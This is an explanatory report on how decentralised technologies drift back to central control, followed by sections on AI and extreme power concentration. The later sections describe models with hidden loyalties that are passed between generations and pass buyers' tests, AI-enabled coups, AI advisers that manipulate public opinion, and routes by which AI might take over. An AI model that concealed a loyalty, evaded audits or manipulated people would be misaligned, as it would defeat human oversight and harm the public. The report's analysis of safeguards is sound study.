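Email, the web and Bitcoin began as systems that anyone could join without permission, and they are old enough that we can see who ended up in control. Crops have a much longer history, and some economists think the choice between wheat and cassava helped determine where states arose, even though nobody first planted either crop to change who held power.

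### Why grain suited rulers

Mayshar, Moav and Pascali argue in *The Origin of the State* (2021) that early states depended on cereals because cereals are easy to tax. Farmers harvest wheat or rice within a short period and store it for the rest of the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look. Grain also keeps well and contains a lot of energy for its weight, which makes it worth carrying to a distant capital. Cassava can stay in the ground until somebody wants to eat it. It rots soon after harvest, so a ruler who seized a village's cassava could not have used most of it.

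Mayshar and colleagues argue that the rise of the first elites depended on how easily outsiders could take food from farmers, rather than on how much the land produced. The conventional theory is that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and that this surplus fed the elites. Mayshar and colleagues reply that a growing population would have eaten the extra food, as seems to have happened when hunter-gatherers became more productive. In their view, a lasting surplus appears once somebody can take part of the crop.

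Mayshar and colleagues tested both theories on about 950 pre-industrial societies, using a scale of political hierarchy that runs from 1 (no authority above the local community) to 5 (a large state). Societies that mainly grew cereals scored 0.70 levels higher than the rest. But hierarchy would be the cause if rulers had made people grow cereals, as they may have done. The researchers therefore used climate data to estimate how many more calories cereals could yield than roots and tubers in each place, because rulers could not change that difference.

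Where this natural advantage was one standard deviation larger, societies were about 21 percentage points more likely to rely on cereals, and their hierarchy was about 0.24 levels higher. If climate affected hierarchy only through the choice of crop, a complete switch to cereals would raise hierarchy by 0.24 ÷ 0.21, or slightly more than one level, roughly the difference between a tribe and a small chiefdom. Once the analysis accounted for cereals, the productivity of the land had no significant effect.

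The voyages after 1492 provide another test because they carried crops between the Americas and the rest of the world, changing which crops grew best almost everywhere. Across the territories of 159 modern countries, hierarchy rose where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals over tubers, but not where they only made the land more productive.

The evidence from the pre-industrial societies is less secure than it looks. In a replication also titled *The Origin of the State*, Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main results almost exactly and then varied the method. When they capped the top 3 per cent of values for the natural advantage of cereals, the main estimate halved and was no longer statistically significant. Among farming societies, those that relied more on farming had more hierarchy, whichever crop they grew. In one version that controlled for climate, hierarchy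 was associated with productive land instead of cereals. They did not re-examine the data on the exchange of crops after 1492.

Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages to estimate the order in which farming, taxes, writing and states appeared. Grain most likely came before states, and it predicted later taxation. Intensive farming was as likely to be a result of states as a cause. They caution that these conclusions depend on their model's assumptions and, in places, on small samples.

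Grain therefore seems fairly likely to have made states easier to build, although the size of the effect is uncertain. If so, a physical property of a technology can shift power even when nobody intends it to. But unlike a ruler, who could not redesign cassava to stop it spoiling, the owner of a software platform can change the platform whenever its users become too independent.

Food that is hard to tax may not have been good for farmers. In Mayshar and colleagues' mathematical model, both bandits and rulers can take farmers' grain, and farmers are better off with a selfish ruler who taxes them and keeps the bandits away than with no ruler.

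### How email and the web recentralised

Recentralisation is the return of control to a few parties in a system designed to spread it. The internet engineer Mark Nottingham explains how it happens in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518), published in 2023 in the series that contains the internet's technical standards. He argues that standards which allow many operators may be necessary to avoid centralisation but are not sufficient.

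Anyone may run an email server, and any server can exchange messages with any other, an arrangement known as federation. Spam then made running a server much harder, because operators had to adopt increasingly complicated defences. Many organisations now pay a specialist to run their email.

The large providers also decide what counts as spam. Suppose one of them handles email for 40 per cent of a small firm's customers and starts rejecting the firm's messages as spam. The firm can no longer email those customers, while the provider's users hardly notice. The firm has little means of appeal, so it will probably move its own email to a large provider, which makes the remaining small servers slightly easier for the large providers to ignore.

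XMPP, a chat standard, lets people on different services talk to each other, much as email does. But services can leave this feature off, and many of the largest ones that used XMPP did. Engineers who publish such a standard cannot make a company with millions of users connect to its rivals.

Websites have also become concentrated on a few companies' machines, although anyone can still run a web server at home. *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (2021) found that five large American companies hosted more than a third of 150 million domains, and that concentration had grown over the previous five years. A single policy change at Cloudflare, the largest host in 2020, moved about 17 million domains to Google, probably without the involvement of most of their owners. The move made Google the largest host in 2021, with 18 per cent of the domains.

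*On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) measured 150 countries and found that those relying more on regional companies usually had less concentrated markets. In many countries, however, large regional companies had market shares that rivalled those of the global ones, so a country can depend less on Silicon Valley and still depend on very few companies.

*Centralization is about Control, not Protocols (Position Paper)* (2021) traces much of this centralisation to what users want. Most people would rather use a service than run a system, and whoever runs the service for them benefits from economies of scale. The paper also gives rural electric cooperatives as an example of small operators succeeding. They were able to run fibre-optic networks without a national operator's full range of skills once they could buy the equipment, voice service and network management as standard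 products from larger companies.

### Mastodon and Bluesky

Mastodon is a social network that has tried to avoid becoming centralised as email did. It consists of many separate servers, each with its own administrator and rules, whose users can follow one another. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) describes two pressures towards centralisation: popular servers attract more users, and a few hosting companies make it cheap and simple to set up a new server. Two servers with different administrators may therefore depend on the same company's machines.

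On Bluesky, each user's posts sit on a personal data server, and users can move to another server without losing their identity. A relay collects new posts from all these servers into one stream. Labellers attach warnings to posts, feed generators choose which ones to recommend, and a component called the App View assembles the result for the user's app. Anyone may run any of these parts, but a relay costs far more to run than a data server for a few people, which needs little storage, because the relay has to keep up with the whole network.

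*Bluesky Report* described the first users to do without Bluesky's infrastructure altogether, which required a separate data server, relay, App View and app. In March 2026 Bluesky announced a grant for an independent copy of the network's public data. In *Introducing Hubble*, fig (2026), the developer building that copy, lists several groups that already host accounts outside the company.

The website Are We Decentralized Yet? measures how concentrated a network's accounts are using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of each operator's percentage share. Four operators with 25 per cent each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one has 70 per cent and three have 10 per cent each, the index is 5,200. The maximum is 10,000, and economists regard anything above 2,500 as highly concentrated. The website sensibly counts all the servers that Bluesky's company runs as one operator.

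An index of accounts can still fail to show who makes the decisions. If 100 companies each hosted 1 per cent of a network's users, the network would score only 100, even if every user saw posts through one company's app and under one company's rules. Moderation on Bluesky raises this problem. Outsiders can run their own moderation services, but users have to find and subscribe to them, whereas the company's service applies to everyone who signs up. That service covers nearly 40 million people by default, according to Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*.

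The default service leaves many potentially harmful posts for others to label. Singh and colleagues agreed with 83.7 per cent of its labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. But in 1,000 random posts, they judged 4.5 times as many to be harmful as the service had labelled. These were the researchers' own judgements, and other people might judge the posts differently.

Bluesky also runs separate labellers to satisfy the authorities in five countries, and users who connect from those countries cannot change the settings. It has applied few of these labels so far, with 31 in Turkey, 68 in Germany, 16 in Brazil, and none in India or Russia. Singh and colleagues could count the labels because Bluesky publishes them. The open design has made the company easier to check, even though most users have stayed with it.

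Decentralised design has not made Bluesky popular. The Desk, a trade publication, reported estimates that the app had about 3 million daily users in July 2026, a quarter fewer than a year earlier. Meta's Threads had 147 million and was growing.

### Bitcoin's mining pools

Bitcoin was supposed to need no trusted operator. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger, and a miner's chance of winning depends on how much computing power it contributes. Nobody can gain influence just by creating fake accounts, because influence requires hardware and electricity.

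Small Bitcoin miners almost never earn a reward on their own. The network adds a block about every ten minutes, or roughly 52,560 a year, so a miner with a millionth of the computing power would wait 19 years on average for a reward. Miners therefore join pools, which combine their power and share the rewards, and the pool's operator usually decides which transactions go into a block.

In June 2014 one Bitcoin mining pool, GHash.IO, briefly reached about half of the network's computing power. An operator with a majority can reverse its own recent payments or keep other people's out of the ledger. Some miners left, which they could do within minutes by pointing their machines at another pool, and GHash.IO promised to stay below 40 per cent. But a handful of pools still produce most of the blocks.

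Nottingham notes that ownership of the coins and control of the software can also be concentrated. He also discusses how Ethereum solved an environmental problem by moving to a method that uses far less electricity. The move required coordinated governance, which most people considered benign but which was still a form of central control.

### Protection on the user's own device

An ad blocker works for its user without anyone else having to join, but most ad blockers run inside a browser, and the browser's maker decides what they may do. Google makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, and earns most of its money from advertising. Chrome extensions could once inspect every request a web page made and block any of them. Google replaced this with a system in which the extension supplies a limited list of rules and Chrome does the blocking. By late 2025 uBlock Origin, one of the most powerful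 blockers, no longer worked in Chrome.

Google had a reasonable argument for restricting extensions in Chrome, because an extension that sees every request can also spy on its user. Simpler blockers still work in Chrome, and people can switch to Firefox, which kept the older method. But YouTube, which Google owns, has also refused to play videos for many people who use a blocker. The company behind Adblock Plus lets some advertisements through and charges large advertisers for this, so it serves advertisers as well as the users who install the blocker to protect themselves.

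Apple's **App Tracking Transparency** worked better because Apple controlled the device. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, and Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Users could hardly have negotiated such a rule with Meta individually.

The rule gave users some privacy, but it also showed how much power Apple had over every company with an iPhone app, and it increased Apple's influence over the market. Apple sells advertising too, so it had an interest in hindering its competitors. In 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it had applied the rule. The authority did not object to the rule's aim, but it found that Apple had made obtaining consent needlessly complicated for other companies.

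People may also ignore a tool that would help them. In an experiment reported in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to the uncensored internet. About half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news. Chen and Yang also gave some students temporary encouragement, including small rewards for answering quizzes about such news. These students kept reading it after the rewards stopped, and their beliefs changed.

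The students' lack of interest was therefore not permanent, but removing the technical barrier did little by itself. Students also passed on little of what they learned. A government could lose control over many people's access and still keep much of its influence over what the public knows.

**End-to-end encryption** is the most promising case. It scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. In 2016 WhatsApp finished turning it on for about a billion users, who did not have to install anything or care about privacy. WhatsApp could no longer read their messages in transit, or be forced to hand them over in readable form.

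WhatsApp can still close an account, change the app and learn who talks to whom. Governments can also press companies to weaken encryption. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud storage to new users in Britain, after the government had demanded access. Even so, encryption has moved one power away from the centre for a great many people, and so far that has mostly lasted.

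Nottingham gives a similar example from the web. Early websites sent pages unencrypted, so network operators could read and alter them. HTTPS encrypts the connection, so a company in between now sees only basic routing information unless one end deliberately gives it access. HTTPS still depends on certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities. A forum of browser makers and certificate authorities oversees these authorities, which gives browser makers a way to protect their users.

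### Bridges, competition and constitutions

Scholars disagree about how much the design affected the outcome in cases like these. Winner's most famous example was the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Relying on a biography of the planner Robert Moses, he wrote that Moses had them built low to keep out buses, and therefore the poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on buses. Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that buses were already banned from the parkways and that other roads led to the beaches. If so, the law excluded these people more than the bridges did.

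Joerges's criticism weakens Winner's example more than his argument. A bridge is usually slower and more expensive to change than a rule. Encryption is likewise somewhat harder to reverse than a promise not to read messages, because the company has to change its software first. The criticism is still a good reason to ask which rules surround a design before attributing an outcome to the design.

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued more broadly that military and economic competition selects technologies over the long run, whatever their designers intend. A society that rejects a weapon or a way of organising factories risks defeat or decline if a rival adopts it. Designers have the most freedom where competition is weak or where several designs perform about equally well.

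If Dafoe is right, a distributed tool that performs worse than a central one will survive only where it faces no competition or where a rule that binds everyone protects it. Email fits this fairly well, since large providers gained ground without anyone planning it. But competition does not always favour central control. *From ideology to design* (Sunyaev, Avital and Lacity, 2026) describes information systems as swinging repeatedly between central and distributed control. Organisations centralise a new system to make it large and reliable, then try to spread control when they start to worry about dependence and accountability.

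Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that decentralisation needs something like a constitution, and criticises proposals to hand AI to the communities it affects. Somebody has to decide who belongs to a community, and a well-organised minority may end up speaking for it. Shared computers also need funding, common standards and a way to settle disputes, and separate communities may not be able to provide these by voluntary agreement.

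The essay recommends dividing authority among overlapping institutions so that none controls a whole area of life. It draws on Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared fisheries, forests and water. The arrangements that lasted were usually run by their users and had several ways to catch rule-breakers, so one failure did not ruin the system. In eastern Spain, local associations share out the water in each canal, and a tribunal in Valencia has settled disputes between them for at least five centuries.

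For AI, the Cosmos Institute suggests that a medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, and insurers could charge careless doctors more. AI companies would then have to satisfy several institutions that they do not control. A reader objected that such bodies may protect their members instead. Taxi drivers, for example, are experts on driving, but they have a reason to call driverless cars unsafe. The institute concedes that none of this would end the concentration of the most powerful models in a few companies.

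### What made the difference

The changes that lasted required little effort from users. WhatsApp's users got encryption without choosing it, while the students in Chen and Yang's study had to decide to look for news they did not know they wanted. Bluesky's users can choose another moderation service, but they start with the company's. A design that depends on millions of people changing a setting will probably be used only by enthusiasts.

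A technology's effect on who holds power also depends on who controls the software or network it runs on. Google could weaken ad blockers in Chrome because they run inside the browser. A network operator cannot weaken HTTPS in the same way, because the browser and the website encrypt the data and the operator only carries it. WhatsApp's encryption falls somewhere between these two cases, because the company gave up the power to read messages but still writes the app.

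Small operators need a way to keep running at a small scale. Spam made mail servers harder to run until many people gave up, whereas rural cooperatives could buy the difficult parts of a fibre network. Bitcoin miners could leave the GHash.IO pool quickly, but they moved to other pools because mining alone still paid irregularly. Being able to leave protects people from one operator's abuse but doesn't necessarily produce more operators.

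Standards can make it easier to leave a service, and Nottingham thinks engineers should aim for this explicitly. Where a dominant company has no reason to connect to its rivals, he sees more promise in combining a standard with a legal duty to use it. XMPP had no such duty behind it, and regulators would struggle to write the specification without engineers. Some functions will still need to be centralised. The internet needs one agreed list of domain names, for example, so a body with representatives of governments, businesses and users oversees it.

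These conditions come from a handful of well-known cases, and patterns are easy to find in hindsight. The cases also suggest that changes may last mainly when they suit somebody powerful enough to impose them. WhatsApp could adopt encryption without giving up its users, and Apple's tracking rule hurt Apple's competitors more than Apple. Designers could still use such a sponsor to remove a particular power, as encryption did, but the sponsor would probably resist a design that threatened its own position.

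## How far these designs would limit extreme concentration of power

The tools described so far mostly address everyday power, such as a landlord's over tenants or a platform's over its customers. Some researchers fear that AI could also let a few people take lasting control of a country, or the world. In its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a call for grant applications that closed in July 2026, Longview Philanthropy calls it plausible that the world could take hard-to-reverse steps in this direction within five years.

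How likely extreme concentration of power is depends on how far and how fast AI advances. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but gave 2116 when asked about occupations instead. The profile also acknowledges that AI may stop improving before it has such large effects, or that competition may keep several developers roughly level. Nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, so the case for worrying rests on arguments and hypothetical scenarios.

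### When rulers no longer need people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a ruler could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person. The ruler would not have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

Workers could lose their bargaining power too. If taxes on people's work supply 80 per cent of a government's revenue and half the workforce strikes, the government loses 40 per cent of its revenue while the strike lasts. If AI companies later supply 90 per cent and workers only 10 per cent, the same strike costs the government 5 per cent. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, discussed this danger in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. The danger resembles the "resource curse" of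 some oil-rich autocracies, whose rulers have little financial reason to care what citizens want.

A loyal assistant could explain all this to a worker, but it could not make the strike cost the government more. Tools for organising large groups could get more people to join, but even a strike by everyone would cost only 10 per cent of revenue. These tools are therefore most useful early, while workers can still win laws or a share of ownership that will last after their bargaining power is gone.

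Dividing control of the weapons themselves would do more to stop an automated army. Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. One way is to put separate junior officers in charge of small groups of weapons. If 100 officers command 100 armed drones each and a coup needs 1,000 drones, a general has to persuade ten officers instead of giving one order. Another is to require several people to approve any order to a large group of weapons, like the k-of-n rule that could protect the tenants' software. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that works even if the AI doesn't behave as intended.

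All of these designs spread control, but the army has to adopt them because citizens cannot install them themselves. A head of state may object that waiting for approvals could lose a war. The off-switch also adds a risk that an enemy could gain control of it and disarm the country.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

Forethought expects access to the best AI to narrow in two ways. Fewer organisations may be able to afford to develop it, or a government may merge them into a single project. Within each organisation, AI may then replace the researchers who now use the strongest models, leaving only a few executives or officials with full access. They might also be able to hide how capable the models are.

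Open-weight models offer some protection because they give everyone a version of the technology, though some months late. That may be enough while progress is steady. But if AI took over AI research and the leading company began making a year's worth of progress every month, a six-month lag would leave everyone else the equivalent of six years behind.

Access to the same model doesn't give people the same power. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Someone with a gaming graphics card might run a few. A company that sells access to everyone also keeps an advantage, because anyone with the full version of a powerful model has far more power than someone who uses it through a restricted service, as *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) points out.

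Spreading computing power more widely would address extreme concentration of power more directly than giving people better assistants. Longview wants allied democracies to build more computing power so that no single country holds it all. This would divide power among states, but the citizens of each would still depend on their own government and its suppliers.

### Models with a hidden loyalty

A secretly loyal model would appear to serve its users while working for somebody else. Forethought imagines a chief executive whose researchers are obedient AI systems. The executive orders them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, and each generation passes it to the next until models with the same loyalty run government departments and weapons. An army that tested its AI before buying it might still miss the loyalty, because the models could already have learned to pass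 such tests. In 2025 Forethought believed that anyone who tried this with a prominent model would struggle to keep it secret, but expected secrecy to become easier as AI takes over research.

Running a model at home does little to stop its developer from building in a hidden loyalty. A fingerprint can show that nobody has changed the model since its release, but the developer may have added the loyalty before then. Forethought wants developers to take a fingerprint immediately after training and store it in several safe places, and to let auditors examine the training data, the code and the history of changes to the code. Publishing a model's parameters reveals none of these records. Longview suggests an independent register of fingerprints, but warns that states could misuse such measures to control who trains models.

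Having several developers may help more. If three independent auditors each have a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one finds it is 87.5 per cent. But if all three use AI from the compromised developer, they may have no chance. The auditors also need AI about as capable as the model they are examining, so exclusive access to the most capable AI makes hidden loyalties harder to find.

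### Mass surveillance

Longview notes that governments and businesses already collect data faster than they can analyse it. If one person can review eight hours of recordings a day, following 10,000 people through their 16 waking hours takes 20,000 reviewers, any of whom might tell a journalist. AI could do the work without human reviewers. According to Longview, near-total surveillance may already be achievable in advanced economies, especially if end-to-end encryption disappears.

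Of the designs in this report, encryption and assistants that run on the user's own device address this danger most directly, because they keep personal data away from anyone who would analyse it. But they cannot hide a face from a street camera or a purchase from a bank. A government can also buy personal data from commercial brokers, and Longview suggests requiring it to disclose these purchases. A badly designed assistant could make surveillance easier by gathering a person's messages, movements and worries in one place.

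### When people cannot tell what is happening

80,000 Hours illustrates the loss of shared understanding with an invented story set in the 2030s. Two AI companies, Apex and Paradox, want to merge, which would give them 60 per cent of the computing used to train and run American AI. Nearly everyone has a personal AI adviser, and citizens ask theirs whether the merger is a good idea. Most of the advisers are older versions of the two companies' own models, and they help to concentrate power by arguing persuasively that the merger serves the national interest.

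Hadshar considers tools for public understanding the most robust response, because they help against power grabs and economic dominance as well as deception. She wants the public to have AI for checking facts and making forecasts. She also wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have the best models, so that the executive branch isn't the only one using them. Audits for secret loyalties address a narrower danger, and she worries that such measures could make a power grab by one group less likely while helping another group to seize power.

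Hadshar thinks smaller groups such as journalists and judges are probably more important checks on power than the public as a whole. Focusing on them also helps adoption, because persuading a few thousand people to use a tool is easier than changing the habits of millions. Longview similarly hopes to give every journalist, judge and legislative staffer the equivalent of an expert research team, and thinks the market may not supply enough such tools. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, so its support for these tools is not independent of hers. She says the whole field is too poorly mapped to set priorities confidently.

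Helping people understand their situation may not be enough to prevent extreme concentration of power. Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue but candidates compete mainly over handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. People go along with this because they are getting richer. A good tool could show them that they had lost control, but they might not mind, and those who did might have no way to regain it.

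### The case for starting with design

Developers can release tools that spread before legislators act. WhatsApp, for example, introduced encryption without a law requiring it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that regulation often arrives only after design choices have had effects that are difficult to undo. Companies can also release tools that concentrate power before any law restricts them.

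A tool on a user's own device doesn't need a central enforcer, which matters because the government itself may be the threat. Citizens can keep using a model that is already on their laptops even if the courts stop functioning and privacy laws no longer protect them.

Good tools could also strengthen the people who defend institutions. A parliamentary committee with five staff cannot read 20,000 pages of military contracts in a week, but it might get through them using AI that it controls. It could then ask why the contracts put every weapon under the same office's command.

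The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* argues that protecting the world against AI catastrophes would remove the security threats that lead people to call for centralisation. Better defences against engineered diseases could therefore help limit concentration of power, even if a central health agency ran them.

Few people have been working on this. In September 2025 the only public grant round that 80,000 Hours knew of was the Future of Life Institute's. Longview has since offered grants, typically of $100,000 to $2 million a year, and tools for citizens are one of its 12 priorities.

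### The danger of spreading powerful systems

The main safety objection to distributed control is that a system strong enough to protect people may also be strong enough to help someone kill them. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that decentralised defence will fail if AI can design cheap weapons that nobody can reliably stop. Every country, company or individual with its own superintelligent AI could then endanger everyone, including by losing control of it. On this view, safety requires a central authority with a strategic advantage over everyone else, which could restrain them much as inspections, sanctions and bombing have restrained nuclear programmes.

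The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of people or organisations that hold a dangerous system. In a hypothetical case where each holder has an independent 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in a year is about 1 per cent with ten holders and 63 per cent with 1,000. If defences stopped 99 per cent of these catastrophes, the risk from 1,000 holders would fall to about 1 per cent. Defence can therefore make wider access safe, but it has to improve as the number of holders grows. It also has to work in every domain, since an attacker can choose the least defended one.

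The objection does not apply to every tool in this report, because a tool that fills in claim forms does not need a model that can design a virus. But the best assistants use general models, so someone who wants an assistant as capable as a large company's may be asking for a model that could also help an attacker.

*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) replies that the atomic bomb is a poor comparison. The bomb was built by a single, tightly controlled national project, whereas AI capabilities spread gradually through the decisions of many people, who could add safeguards along the way. The paper considers the benefits of wider access immense, but warns against rushing to expand it without enough protection.

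The entrepreneur Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that restricting access lets a handful of private companies decide who may work on the most advanced AI and which research is permissible. He takes the risks of misuse seriously, but thinks people have hardly examined the assumption that central control is the answer.

The conflict is clearest in computer security, where the skill needed to find and repair a flaw can also be used to exploit it. A company that kept the best model to itself could break into systems that nobody else could defend, but if it released the model to everyone, criminals would have it too. Forethought would give access first to the people who secure critical systems. According to one estimate listed by Epoch AI, open-weight models are only six to seven months behind the best models in cyber capabilities. If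 that lag holds, a hospital with early access would have about half a year to repair its systems before criminals could run a similar model without anyone's permission.

### Sharing access without releasing everything

Forethought's answer is to vary access by capability. The last column of the table is an inference from its recommendations.

| Capability | Who should have access | What this leaves for tools that users control |
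|---|---|---|
| Military | Not the public, and several government bodies should oversee its development and use | Almost nothing |
| Cyber | First those who secure critical systems, then more people | Tools that find and repair flaws, after a delay |
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors | Tools for checking models |
| Strategy | Usually the public | Assistants that advise people, negotiate for them or help them organise |

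The table suggests that most of the tools in this report could spread fairly safely. But a single general model may have all four capabilities, so its developer would have to block some of them. Users can often remove such safeguards from an open-weight model by retraining it. The Future of Life Institute funded the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, to seek proposals for safeguards that resist tampering. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether anyone can train highly capable models that are safe to release openly.

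Safeguards that worked would also take some control away from users. The developer would permanently decide what users could not teach their own copies of a model. Most people would accept this for biological weapons, but a developer could use the same method to stop the model from helping the developer's competitors.

Several bodies could instead share control of an unreleased model. Forethought suggests auditors, government AI safety institutes and representatives of all the major political parties, among others, who would monitor one another's use. It strongly recommends against letting only one actor have a dangerous capability. Banning everyone from using the capability can also be risky, because an insider who got round the safeguards would be the only person with access.

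This kind of sharing limits the power of whoever runs the model, but ordinary citizens would have to rely on their representatives, so it is closer to constitutional government than to putting an assistant on every phone. Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill prefer an arrangement based on Intelsat, which began as an international organisation for communications satellites. In their version, an international body would contract with several competing developers instead of merging them into one project.

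### Buterin's fallback measures

In *d/acc*, Buterin considers what to do if defensive technology is not ready in time. His first measure is legal liability, which he prefers to place on users because they decide how to use the AI. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider holding liable the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He also suggests making the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over liable for the resulting harm. This would give banks and laboratories a strong reason to secure their systems, but it could also ruin a small clinic that had taken reasonable care.

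Liability would not restrain armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely cause of an AI disaster. If he thought something stronger was necessary, he would support a way to pause industrial AI hardware. Each chip would stop working unless it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one without military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the bodies could not quietly exempt one country's army. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Consumer devices would be exempt, so people could keep running their own assistants.

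The chips need all three signatures, so any one body could stop them by refusing to sign. If each body had a 2 per cent chance a year of refusing without good reason, independently of the others, the chance of an unjustified stoppage would be about 6 per cent a year. A two-of-three rule would cut that to about 0.12 per cent, but two bodies would then have to agree to stop the chips in a real emergency.

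Buterin calls both measures temporary, because he expects a laptop to be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He wants to use the time to build defences against the three ways he thinks AI might take over: hacking computers, creating a plague, and persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. These defences could also make it harder for people to seize power, but they would not stop a ruler who already had an obedient army of machines.

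### What design needs from law and institutions

Most of these designs depend on institutions to protect against a coup. Auditors cannot look for hidden loyalties unless somebody gives them access to the training data, and an army has to agree to divide control of its weapons. Governments can write both requirements into contracts with AI suppliers. Forethought points out that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own, so a contract may survive a change of policy.

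Forethought and Longview also want AI systems to follow the law, but it is hard to specify what that requires. Longview asks what an AI should do with an order that looks valid but that a court would probably overturn. An AI that refuses substitutes its own prediction for the court's judgement, but one that obeys may let the order do its damage before any judge sees it.

Antitrust law could help preserve several developers whose models can check one another. But Forethought sees signs of a natural monopoly in advanced AI, because developing a model is enormously expensive and serving one more customer costs little. Competition can also push developers to neglect safety. The Future of Life Institute has funded a project on when American agencies should consider national security in AI antitrust cases.

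**Public AI** could give people a capable assistant that does not depend on a company's profits. But if the government owned the only strong model, officials would have the exclusive access that Forethought fears. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that closer government supervision of AI companies will make it harder for a company to seize power, but may make it easier for officials. A public model is therefore safer when other providers also offer strong models.

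Design and oversight can support each other more directly. Forethought's tools for structured transparency could help a committee check an agency's claims, but the committee would still need a legal right to the records and the power to act on what it finds. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues go further and propose dividing authority among many institutions, with checks and balances among citizens, states, businesses and AI systems. They count some AI systems as actors because these systems influence society, but they do not claim that the systems are persons.

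A leader who wants to seize power may try to remove any of these safeguards. Forethought thinks they are still worth having, partly because many people would try to seize power only if it were easy. A president who needs the consent of ten officers, two suppliers and a court may never try, even if a more determined president could eventually overcome all of these checks.
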